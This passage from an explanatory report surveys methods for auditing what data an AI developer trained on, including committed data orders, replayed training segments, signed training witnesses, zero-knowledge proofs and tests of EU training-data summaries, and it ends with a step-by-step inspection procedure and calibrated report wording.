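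In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) analyse how much of the space of possible data could replace a given record while matching its gradient to within ε. Under certain conditions, this volume shrinks in proportion to ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions of the data and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. With d − r = 20 and ε = 0.01, that factor is 10⁻²⁰. They conclude that replacements must look abnormal and that statistical tests could expose them. The result shows that nobody would find a replacement by chance, but it is weaker evidence against a deliberate search, because even a tiny set can contain a replacement that a forger could find, and because the theory treats data as continuous, which text is not.

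The best protection is for the developer to commit to the order of the data before training. Choi and colleagues say their hashed order rules out forged logs of this kind, because replacing one record would change the position of all the others. A developer that didn't commit to an order before training can't do so afterwards.

### Replaying random parts of a run

Later methods mostly build on re-running selected parts of a transcript. *SciCheck* (2026) deals with how to select them. The developer publishes a hash of its checkpoints at the end of each pass over the data. A public source of randomness then determines which segments the inspector will check, so the developer can't prepare those segments specially and can delete the others to save space.

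Two methods account for differences between processors. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) has the developer train at higher precision and record its rounding decisions so that an auditor can reproduce them. This slows training and takes extra storage. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) instead measure how much gradients differ between honest runs on different processors and reject anything outside that range. OVIG caught every attack they tried, even with 2,000 training steps between checkpoints, and increased computation by 14.3%.

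In the same tests, at least one attack got past Proof-of-Training-Data. The attacks tested made small, targeted changes to the updates, and Choi and colleagues had already said that their method would miss small changes to the weights. OVIG was built for a customer who pays another company to train on a known dataset, so its inspectors hold all the data from the start.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) comes closest to checking completeness. Its software runs alongside training and records a signed entry for every update, with hashes of the data and short summaries of the weights before and after. It also repeats a random 1% of the updates. If the developer slips undeclared data into 300 updates, the software has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%, chance of repeating at least one of them, but the chance is only 1% if the data goes into a single update. An inspector can use the finished record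 to ask whether a given text was in the training data and also whether it was absent.

Liu and Sharma tested the software on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. On the largest, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. They report that the software reliably detects added data and that Choi and colleagues' method does not, though the comparison covers only that method's memorization test, not its re-running of segments. The software's main weakness is that it runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't tamper with the protected program that signs the record, but an inspector may not want to make that assumption about a company with great technical resources.

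A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its inputs, would avoid that assumption. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) argues that the method can work for the largest training runs. Liang, Guo and colleagues (*zkLLMPoT*, 2026) consider that proving the whole run would take too much computation to be practical for models of this type. In their scheme, the developer instead commits to the finished weights, the auditor picks some texts, and the developer proves how well the model scores on them.

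This could let an inspector run a membership test on weights that the developer keeps secret, though it proves nothing directly about the training data. For a model with 13 billion weights, Liang and colleagues estimate that each proof takes 131 seconds for the operations they cover. At that speed, scoring 100 suspect texts and 100 non-members would take at least seven hours, which is practical for a serious dispute.

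### Whether legal declarations are detailed enough to test

Few developers have to provide a transcript, but the European Union requires a public summary of training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary lists the large public datasets, the top 10% of domains, the crawlers that collected web pages, and the period of collection. Other parts can be much vaguer, because the Commission asks for little about licensed data, requires providers to name other private datasets only if the public already knows of them, and lets providers state the amount of each type of data as one of three very broad ranges.

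| Part of the summary | What an inspector can test | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Each dataset, after downloading it | No trace of a listed dataset, given high measured power; a clear trace of an unlisted one |
| Top 10% of scraped domains | Pages from the listed domains | A clear trace of an unlisted domain that must have been large enough to qualify |
| Licensed and private data | Little without the developer's help | Almost nothing |
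| Models whose outputs the developer used | Resemblance to each possible teacher | A clear trace of an unnamed teacher |

Most undeclared text would therefore not contradict a summary. If an inspector proves that a developer trained on a small news site, the developer can answer that the site was outside the top 10%. A negative result is no easier to use, because the summary doesn't include the number of pages the developer took from a listed domain, and without it the inspector can't tell how strong a trace to expect. A company that modifies someone else's model also has to describe only the data it added, so an inspector may have to read the original model's summary too.

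The summaries developers have published often fall short even of these requirements. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), an Irish research group, grades them for transparency and usefulness. Its *Enforcement day is here!* counted 39 summaries when enforcement began in August 2026 and found them generally not detailed enough. By December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* had found 80 summaries, and 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 received a C and a D+. The small French developer Pleias received an A+ for both, so the template doesn't prevent a good summary.

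A developer could make its declaration testable without revealing the texts. It could publish a single hash, computed as a tree from the hashes of all its documents, and later prove that a particular document was on the list without showing the others. Choi and colleagues suggest such a tree for their own scheme. If the developer also fixed the order in advance and set aside a random held-out sample, an inspector would have what the order test and dataset inference need. The hash would still prove only what was on the list, and the developer would need a training transcript to show that it trained on that list and nothing else.

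### An inspection in order

1. **Fix the claims.** Write down which datasets the developer says it used, in which versions, and which models supplied outputs. Record a hash of the model file and ask what alterations the developer made after training.
2. **Ask for records.** Find out whether the developer committed to its data, its order or its checkpoints before training. If it did, check the commitments, test the order and re-run randomly chosen segments.
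3. **Choose the tests.** Decide on the suspect datasets, the scores, the reference model and the error rates before computing any scores.
4. **Check the comparison texts.** Try to separate them from the suspect texts with a classifier that doesn't use the model. If it succeeds, find better ones.
5. **Measure both error rates on the finished model.** Use known non-members for false positives, including close neighbors of the suspect texts, and known members for power.
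6. **Test the declared datasets one at a time.** A positive result for one source is not evidence for another.
7. **Test the suspected datasets.** Correct for their number, then repeat any positive with fresh texts and new comparison texts. Look for long verbatim passages, and run the same test on a model that can't have used the data.
8. **Hear the developer's explanation.** Check whether the text also appears in a declared source or in a teacher's outputs.
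9. **Report the result with its error rates**, in words no stronger than those below.

| Outcome | Wording it justifies |
|---|---|
| Positive for a declared dataset | "The developer trained the model on at least some of this dataset or on copies of it." |
| Negative for a declared dataset, high measured power | "We found no trace of this dataset, although the test detects comparable data at least 99% of the time. This contradicts the declaration." |
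| Negative for any dataset, power unknown | "The test was inconclusive." |
| Confirmed positive for an undeclared dataset | "The model very probably learned from text in this dataset, directly, from copies or through another model." |
| The same, with copies and teachers ruled out and a duty to declare the dataset | "The declaration is very probably incomplete." |
| Negative for an undeclared dataset, high measured power | "The developer probably did not use this dataset in an amount that the test could detect." |
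| Negative for every suspected dataset | "We found none of the datasets on our list. We cannot say whether the developer used others." |
| Transcript passes, with commitments made before training | "The records fit the declared corpus. Undeclared data in 300 or more updates would have had at least a 95% chance of detection." |
| Transcript fails by more than hardware differences can explain | "The declared data and settings do not reproduce the reported run." |

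The percentages and the number of updates in these sentences are examples. The inspector would replace them with the figures measured in each case.
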